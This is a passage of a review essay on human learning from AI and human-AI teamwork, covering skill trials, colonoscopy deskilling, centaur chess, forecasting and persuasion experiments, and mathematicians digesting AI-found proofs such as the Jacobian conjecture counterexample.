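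Stronger players asked for analysis more often and were much more likely to ask after a failure. They also benefited more from the analysis, so the gap between strong and weak players widened. But the players chose when to ask, and those willing to look at their mistakes may improve faster for other reasons.

Older chess computers, by contrast, mainly helped weaker players. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of competitive programmers, Yao (2026) estimates that training with these computers added roughly 11 Elo points a year, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. The effects may differ because playing against a computer gives people practice whether or not they understand its moves, whereas engine analysis is of little use to a player who cannot see why the recommended move is better.

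### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

Grandmasters who study with a chess engine still have to find every move themselves in a tournament. AI for colonoscopy, however, marks suspicious growths on the screen during the examination, so doctors might gradually search less carefully.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. This is the study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, examined 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and 648 patients without AI in the three months afterwards. With samples of this size, the true fall could be from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

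Nobody assigned the patients at random. If the clinics tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, fewer of the remaining patients would have had growths to find, and the rate would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill. The doctors may also have been busier in the later period and spent less time on each examination.

The figures for examinations with AI make explanations like these more likely. In the later months, doctors using AI found growths in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before without it. Deskilling could explain this only if the AI failed to make up for the skill the doctors had lost. A change in the patients or in working conditions would explain both falls. It would also be surprising if such experienced doctors lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months.

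Yao describes this fall as a harm from AI that researchers have "measured", which is too strong, because the study does not establish that AI made the doctors worse. Deskilling is still a reasonable worry, and the study is a good reason to run a proper trial.

Yao also mentions a counterexample from a call centre where an AI assistant suggested replies to staff. During outages, staff who had used the assistant still dealt with customers faster than they had before it was introduced. They had presumably picked up some of its better replies, much as Lira and colleagues' volunteers learned from an example letter.

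### What decides whether skill grows

Learners in the trials seem to benefit from having to work something out, such as why a program has crashed or how to adapt an example. This partly supports teachers, who often say that students learn by making an effort, but time and typing are poor measures of the effort that matters. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who copied out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it in, and Lira and colleagues' volunteers learned more even though they did less.

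Designers can require this. In one trial that Walker and colleagues review, an AI tutor on a mathematics site for American middle schools improved pupils' results on the practised material only when they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Even then, a later test showed no significant overall improvement.

Learners sometimes do better when they get the answer immediately than when they have to struggle for it. In another trial in the review, 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some immediately got the right answer with an explanation, while others got encouragement and hints before they saw the answer. The first group did better on the later test, though they reported less mental effort. This appears to conflict with the Turkish trial, where the tutor that held back answers did less harm. But the American students had made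 an attempt before they got the answer and explanation, while many of the Turkish students seem to have asked for the answer without making an attempt. The Turkish tutor that held back answers also had guidance from teachers, which may have mattered just as much.

The order of practice problems can also affect learning. In Taiwan, 770 high-school students took a five-month Python course with the same AI tutor. Some received problems in an order that adapted to their performance, while the rest followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Students given the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided certification exam, and beginners gained most. Every student had the tutor, so the trial does not show whether the tutor itself helped.

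Experienced workers sometimes learn more from using AI than beginners do. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers used AI to draft documents and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did about as well as their control group on average, but more of them did very well and more did very badly. Senior lawyers can presumably tell a good draft from a bad one and notice what makes it good. Apparently some juniors could learn this from the AI, while others let it do the drafting and missed the practice.

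If that pattern holds elsewhere, experts are better placed than beginners to learn from AI, which is a hopeful sign that top researchers could learn from advanced systems. But becoming an expert takes years of practice, and AI now does much of the work that used to provide that practice.

These trials also compare learners with people who don't use AI, rather than with the AI itself. They can show that people improve, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the gap between people and AI is narrowing, since in most cases the AI could already handle the material before the students started.

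Few studies follow people long enough to see expertise develop. In the Stanford review, the studies that found lasting gains tested for them only three days to a week later.

Yao's own study covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those who showed these signs more strongly after ChatGPT came out improved slightly less. Users who were one standard deviation higher on these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, which is roughly 6% of the average gain.

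Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Among newer entrants to one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted further towards apparent AI use were on teams that scored somewhat higher, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise and exclude those who use it instead of practising. That may be right, but solving problems at the first attempt, which was treated as a sign of AI use, can also mean that a programmer has improved, with or without AI. The shift also did not clearly coincide with the release of ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, which makes it harder to attribute to either.

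A randomised trial lasting several years would be much better evidence, but few people would agree to go without AI for that long, and the AI would change during the trial. The Turkish students used GPT-4, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers had a chat assistant that waited for questions. Programmers now often give a whole task to an AI agent, which writes and tests the code. Shen and Tamkin expect this to reduce learning further, because the programmer doesn't even have to think about what to ask.

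## Comparative tests: people working with AI against AI alone

Most learning experiments take the AI away before the final test. People usually keep it at work, so their performance with AI may matter more than their unaided skill. Many people who accept that AI will outperform unaided experts still expect an expert with AI to outperform the AI alone. If they are right, people could still contribute after AI had surpassed every unaided expert.

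### When overruling an AI helps

A team can beat its AI only if the person has knowledge the AI lacks and can recognise when to overrule it. The hypothetical doctor gets 86 scans in 100 right with the help of an AI that gets 90 right alone. The doctor might have overruled the AI 12 times, correcting four of its ten mistakes but replacing eight right answers with wrong ones. A doctor who knew just as much but was better at judging when to overrule the AI might have corrected the same four mistakes and introduced only two. The team would then have got 92 right, two more than the AI alone.

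More generally, suppose the AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases. The person corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction f of its right ones. Then

team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = c × e − f × (1 − e)

The team does better than the AI alone only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the person must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and when it is wrong 1% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. Someone whose judgement never changes can therefore go from improving an AI's results to worsening them because the AI has improved. The remaining mistakes will probably also be harder to spot.

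### Human–AI teams in chess

In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. The computers stopped both players from making tactical blunders, which removed much of Kasparov's usual advantage.

"Freestyle" tournaments later let people use engines without restriction. Two American amateurs with three computers won a well-known one in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method was better than a powerful machine alone, and also better than a strong player with a machine and a worse method. *The Rise and Fall*, a history of these teams, calls this "Kasparov's Law".

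The humans chose openings that suited their own engine or exposed weaknesses in the opponent's. They also ran several engines at once and decided which to follow when the engines disagreed. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), choosing between engines mattered more than the human's own judgement of the position. An amateur could do it well because it required knowing which program to trust in which kind of position. No engine of the time had that knowledge.

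The teams' advantage over engines playing alone is less clear than the tournament stories suggest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to grade 850 performances from the eight largest freestyle events, held between 2005 and 2008. It also graded about as many performances by engines playing alone in those years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the hundred performances that most often matched Stockfish's top-ranked move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines'.

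Both measures have problems. Human players, even with an engine, tend to steer games towards positions with few reasonable moves, where it is easier to match Stockfish. But the engines that made the smallest mistakes mostly played in matches with more thinking time than the freestyle teams had. The safest conclusion is that good teams were at least competitive with the best engines in 2008, about ten years after Deep Blue's victory.

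The human contribution shrank as the engines improved. Marginal Revolution wrote that by 2024 engines had for years been so strong that it no longer made sense for a human to choose between them. Choosing between engines became useful again once there were strong ones built on quite different principles, such as Stockfish and AlphaZero, but by then a program made the choice.

*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) estimates how much occasional help from a chess engine improves a human player's results. A player with the white pieces scores 0.51 on average against an equal opponent. One well-chosen engine move raises this to 0.67, and four raise it to 0.91, a gain of about 400 points by the Elo formula. A player who takes the engine's advice on every move always wins. These gains come from the engine, and a person who replaced a few of an engine's moves with worse ones could presumably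 lower its results by a similar amount.

Correspondence chess should give people their best chance to contribute, since players can use engines and have days to think about each move. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. This may be because engines leave people almost nothing to add, but people could also be making a small contribution that doesn't change the results. A better test would match a leading correspondence player against a novice who plays whatever the engine recommends, with both given the same engine, hardware and time.

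### The 2024 meta-analysis

Chess is only one task, and it suits computers unusually well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

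The human-AI teams usually beat the people working alone, but some reports made the result sound worse than it was. Martech Zone, a marketing site, wrote that combining humans and AI gives worse outcomes "than either working alone".

Teams scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better partner on decision tasks, such as classifying an image or making a diagnosis. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text, they scored 0.19 standard deviations above the better partner. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, and only about a tenth of the results came from those tasks.

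The results also depended on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who were hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not tell when the AI was wrong, while people who were good at identifying birds could. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a commentary on the meta-analysis, warns designers that people who do a task worse than the AI also supervise it badly.

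These results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the experiments predate GPT-4 and many used simple classifiers rather than general-purpose models. If teams gain mainly where the person is stronger, they should gain on fewer tasks as AI improves. The 2026 follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, found an average shortfall of 0.35, which is consistent with this, but the studies vary too much to show that better AI caused the larger shortfall.

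### Pooling separate answers

A team can combine separate answers from people and AI systems, as when several doctors vote on a diagnosis, instead of letting a person overrule the AI.

This approach has produced the best recent evidence in favour of teams. Researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 realistic written cases, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only medical professionals or only AI models. Adding an AI model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses, as did adding people to a group of AI models.

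The mixed groups did better because people and AI models made different kinds of mistakes. If several models share a blind spot, they may all give the same wrong answer, and adding another similar model won't help. A doctor without that blind spot can improve the group's answer even if the doctor is less accurate overall. Pooling answers also avoids the hardest part of the overruling problem, because nobody needs to know in advance which of the others is wrong.

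Pooling still stops helping if one side becomes much better than the other, because the weaker side then adds more errors than it cancels. Written cases also leave out much of what doctors do, such as examining patients and deciding what to ask them. This could bias the comparison in either direction. For example, it may hide an advantage of doctors, who can learn things at the bedside that nobody has typed into the AI.

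### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions in 2025 to test their view that chance limits how well anyone can do many tasks, and that people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They had in mind "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

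They admitted that the predictions were not fully precise. For example, they had not settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters (giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low) or impatience in persuaders.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, lists the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that evidence has falsified or soon will, and compares them with past claims about chess. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on both forecasting and persuasion.

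### Forecasting contests

The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. AI systems took the top two places in its summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won the Cup before. In the spring Cup, humans had come first and second and an AI third.

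General-purpose models had done less well than specialised forecasting systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the results of bots that Metaculus itself ran. One based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and one based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026.

The Cup is a fairly loose test of the prediction. Its questions cover many subjects besides geopolitics, and in a large field someone will always have a lucky season. It also seems to reward persistence. The Gemini bot came 37th both overall and among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it had also answered more than three-quarters of them. People have jobs and get tired, while a bot can research every question and update its forecasts every day. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes such tournament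 results as closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head contests. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, whose AI came third in the spring.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

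| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Each season's comparison uses current bots and professionals, so it avoids the problem with the Go records, in which improving players were graded against a fixed engine. People's lead over AI grew during the first half of 2025 but had almost vanished a year later.

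The summer result is a statistical tie. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies that the true difference could be about six points in either direction. That range rules out anything close to the 20-point lead professionals had a year earlier, but either side could still have a useful advantage. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

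Pooling forecasts helped the bots only when Metaculus pooled good ones. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the ten best. Similarly, a person joining a group of AI forecasters would presumably improve its forecasts only if they were fairly good or made different mistakes from the AIs.

The human forecasters in these contests probably used some AI themselves. De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use it to find information and to supplement their analysis. He estimates that in half an hour an AI can do research that would take him a week. It is unclear how much the ten professionals used AI in summer 2026, and this affects what the tie means. If they relied on it heavily, people with AI did no better than AI alone, and their own judgement added nothing measurable. If they hardly used it, they matched the best bots with their own skill and might have beaten them with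 more help.

In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of AI help directly by having 991 people answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant that gave advice based on the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Others had an assistant designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened). A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Both assistants made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's.

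Oddly, deliberately poor advice helped about as much as good advice. One question with extreme results partly explains this. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The trial is evidence that AI improves ordinary people's forecasts. But it compared people who had better and worse assistants, so it cannot show whether they forecast better than the good assistant would have alone.

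Forecasters also disagree about whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. But the superforecasters' predictions used in the comparison date from 2024. If good forecasters have improved since then, perhaps by using AI, the benchmark would not show it.

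Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It argues that the forecasts of an AI that relies on market prices will move whenever the market does, while experienced forecasters can resist overreacting to the news. It had not found AI to equal its forecasters in its own work for clients, though that was a small sample. It also said that Metaculus's professionals had led "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, which was fair for the first half of 2025 but not for the two seasons in 2026.

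By November, Alexander (2026) considered AI at least as good as top humans on standard questions, such as who will win an election. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, he thought it was still unknown how well AI handles less standard ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. People may still have an advantage on those questions, though nobody has shown that they do.

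So far, the results do not clearly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people. In the strictest comparison, AI only tied with them. Their theory predicts a tie, because if chance sets a limit that people have nearly reached, AI should catch up and then stop. But AI could also be tied with people temporarily, on its way to overtaking them. The small change between spring and summer 2026 is too uncertain to distinguish these explanations, but the next few seasons should help. If the bots pull well ahead, people cannot have been as close to the limit as Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

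### Persuasion experiments

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, including 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

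The human persuaders were chosen for their skill. Some were the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. Others were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations, or elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
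|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person belonged to.

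Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the debaters could learn from the AI that had beaten them, as Go players had. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters practised against it, read the instructions it had been given and saw how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind. They could also pick any point in a past conversation and see what the AI would have written.

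Afterwards the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims. But their effect grew by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when each group is compared with the AI in its own experiment. Since the debaters gained only one point, roughly half of that fall seems to have come from the AI performing worse. Eight hours is also short compared with the years Go professionals have spent with engines.

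The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about human length at human speed. Without these limits, the AI wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With them, the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across people and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

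The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can say, rather than from better arguments. Speed mattered a great deal in written conversation, at least, although Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was irrelevant to most tasks. Because the AI changed opinions so much more than people did, it also seems unlikely that people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can do.

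None of the persuaders could use AI during a conversation, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to enforce this. The experiment therefore compares people who had at most trained with AI against AI alone. A debater who pasted in the AI's messages would presumably do as well as the AI. For human–AI teams, the important question is whether a debater could do better by editing those messages, for example after noticing that the other person was losing interest, and the experiments don't answer it.

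The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

Agreeing with a policy proposal requires no sacrifice, so the first three experiments do not test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. The fourth comes closer, because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

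Before these experiments began, Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to a similar evaluation of AI models, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. The objection applies even more strongly when the sum is only £1. Someone who gives a few pence to a children's charity may be glad to have done so, unlike someone who gives their savings to a fraudster. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as low-stakes. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people can match AI at persuasion in text, but the narrower prediction about getting people to harm their own interests remains largely untested.

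## Case reports and surveys: how mathematicians and scientists absorb AI results

Contests and experiments mostly test people and AI on tasks that both can already do. In mathematics, AI systems now settle questions that people had tried for decades to answer, so experts can learn from results that no human could have taught them. The researchers who taught AlphaZero's chess ideas to four grandmasters prepared the lessons carefully, whereas AI companies have published hundreds of mathematical results, often with little explanation.

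Checking that such a result is correct, understanding why it is true, and building on it to prove something new are different tasks. Checking has become by far the fastest, because AI systems can often write a version of their proof for Lean, a program that verifies every step mechanically. This makes it almost certain that the theorem is true but doesn't explain why. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that went beyond a 2016 theorem of his. He presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but said he would need some time to digest it.

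### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, a friend had asked him about the conjecture, and he had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to work on it during the football World Cup final.

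The conjecture dates from 1939 and is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For a map that turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers, the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point, and anyone can calculate it from the map's formulas. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, nearby inputs have different outputs, so the map can be undone locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original everywhere.

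Fable's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map can't be undone, because that output doesn't reveal which of the three inputs it came from. A reader can check this in a few minutes. The third of the map's formulas, for example, is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, and for the second input it gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, the third coordinate of that output. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents a computer-checked version dated 20 July.

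The formulas did not show how they had been found. Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He pointed out that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once. The three formulas together have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

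### What Tao reconstructed

Others had already explained the example geometrically, but Tao wanted a version that used little algebraic geometry and had as few unexplained coincidences as possible. He called it an exercise for himself. He started by multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic Q = cs² + dst + et² to get a cubic. This loses information, because a typical cubic has three linear factors and any of them could have been L.

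Tao's change of variables turns each input of Fable's map into a pair (L, Q). The three inputs that share an output are three ways of factoring the same cubic, s²t − t³/4.

| Input to Fable's map | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

The multiplication map also has to be locally reversible. Tao ensures this by allowing only pairs L and Q with no common root, and by fixing their scale, which rules out doubling L and halving Q to get the same product. A small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, so L's root stays apart from Q's and the product still determines which root belongs to which polynomial.

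Finally, the inputs must form ordinary three-dimensional space. L and Q together have five coefficients, and fixing the scale leaves four dimensions, so Tao keeps only the pairs whose product satisfies one further condition, which in his version is that the coefficient of s²t is 1. There are essentially three types of condition, and for one of them the remaining pairs are equivalent to ordinary space. Writing the multiplication map in the coordinates of that space recovers Fable's formulas, apart from trivial changes.

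Tao could prove this last step by calculation, but wrote that he did "not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle". The AI supplied the formulas, and two days later Tao could give good reasons for most of what they did. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. Mathematicians can now look for such maps by starting with something naturally three-to-one, like splitting up a cubic, and searching for a slice of it that is ordinary space.

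### From one example to a general theorem

Others were building on the example before Tao's post appeared. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that a mathematician named Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples by 20 July. Gao's paper extended the construction to every higher dimension in August. The main idea was Gao's, and Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing. By October, *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) had extended the counterexample to a related conjecture.

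*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of the step that puzzled Tao. Van Dobben de Bruyn, who used no AI, proved a general theorem about when a certain kind of geometric space becomes ordinary space after two pieces are cut out of it. The theorem covers Tao's slice and also rules out the other two types, which many online explanations had not tried to do. But he notes that the first geometric explanation, a day after Alpöge's announcement, came from someone who had also used AI to find it. Mathematicians understood this example remarkably quickly, but with help from AI.

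Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985, asked in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) how anyone could have found the counterexample without AI. One of his former students noticed that the third formula in Fable's map is a product, x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No formula in a reversible map can be a product like this, so van den Essen looked for a map containing the simplest suitable product he could think of, x + x²y + x³z. He then made the simplest choice at each step and arrived at essentially Fable's map, using mathematics an undergraduate could follow.

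Van den Essen knew that a counterexample existed and had a clue from Fable's version, so this was not an independent discovery. But it suggests that the example had been within specialists' reach. He already knew the polynomial x + x²y and had assumed that extending it to a counterexample in three dimensions was too much to hope for. For experts, the most useful thing to learn from an AI may sometimes be that an answer exists. In a similar case in May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that believing the conjecture was true probably limited people's progress.

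### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver has to set n switches on or off so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that no method could reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of n. The new algorithms take

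2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O stands for a constant multiple. The exponent grows more slowly than n, though only just.

Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the blog of the complexity theorists Fortnow and Gasarch (2026). Simplification continued for at least a month. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass's "elementary refutation" appeared in late November, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites it and develops the subject further. A simpler proof is usually a good sign that somebody has understood the original, but it is a weaker sign now that AI can simplify proofs too. The #SAT paper used ChatGPT and Claude to explore ideas for its own proofs.

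Many published results depended on the hypothesis, and theorists had to find out which of them could be recovered without it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) did this in November in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, using a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms don't refute. Under this hypothesis, no method can reduce the exponent to a lower power of n, such as n^0.99. Most of the old results still hold in a slightly weaker form. For example, for the problem of finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossing lines, the old hypothesis ruled out any method whose exponent grew more slowly than n^0.5. The 1990 hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. Some finer results, which depend on logarithmic factors in the exponent, don't carry over.

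Brunner and colleagues needed to know how fast the new algorithms run but not how they work. So people can build on an AI's result before they understand it, at least when they need only the conclusion. In this case the conclusion has no direct practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any practical benefit would have to come from a person or an AI adapting the ideas behind the result.

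### Minimum spanning trees

If each link in a network has a weight, such as its length, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point with the smallest total weight. Computer scientists already had a method that runs in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) solved a decades-old open problem by giving a linear-time method without randomness, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

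This division of labour is good for learning. The paper's readers get an explanation from people who know the field, and at least three experts now understand a new method. Other researchers noticed quickly, and *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cited the paper before the end of the month. But although Khanna and his colleagues learned the AI's method, their account doesn't suggest that they could have found it themselves, or that they would find the next one without AI.

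### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released an AI model's solutions to 372 open problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and used roughly three hours of heavy computing for each one it solved.

Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, since about 2009. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain sets of equations. She told him that OpenAI's paper was too badly written to read without AI help. She then spent nearly all her time on it for several weeks, working with Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she had given two talks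 on the proof and identified its main innovation, a new kind of code, along with smaller tricks that she thought other researchers could use.

That is fast for such an important proof. But if each of the 372 results took four experts three weeks to understand, understanding them all would take about 4,500 weeks of one person's work, or 86 years. A thousand mathematicians could do it in five weeks if they did nothing else and each knew the right field, but the AI would keep producing results in the meantime. This estimate may be too high, since many of the 372 are presumably easier than the Unique Games Conjecture.

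How a company releases its results also affects how people absorb them. When an Anthropic model found the crucial idea for faster solutions to two long-studied problems in computing, the company paid Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write up and announce a version that people could follow. Aaronson contrasts this with OpenAI's release, which set off a race to explain messy proofs for uncertain credit. He also sees a drawback in Anthropic's approach, because a private company chooses which mathematicians present the work.

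### What researchers report

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations in the summer of 2026 with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. Many thought AI would be good for their work, at least in the short term. Quite a few had already found it somewhat useful in research, and they seemed to think it would keep assisting people rather than replace them. The conversations show what these mathematicians believe about their work, not how much they have learned from AI, and such a small group may not be typical of the profession.

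Other researchers were more worried. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession* (2026) reports that top mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in early August to discuss what would be left for people to do once AI is superhuman at mathematics. In mid-September Aaronson wrote that he no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about their careers. Four days after OpenAI's October release, the computer scientist Clément Canonne told other senior academics in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* (2026) that they owed their students a plan, though he admitted that they did not really know what to do.

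### Fast learning and a growing queue

This evidence may show that people learn new ideas quickly once an AI has found them. Tao needed two days, the first simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis took days, and van den Essen's derivation needs no advanced mathematics. A more pessimistic reading is that AI now produces results faster than people can absorb them, and that fewer people will train for the job.

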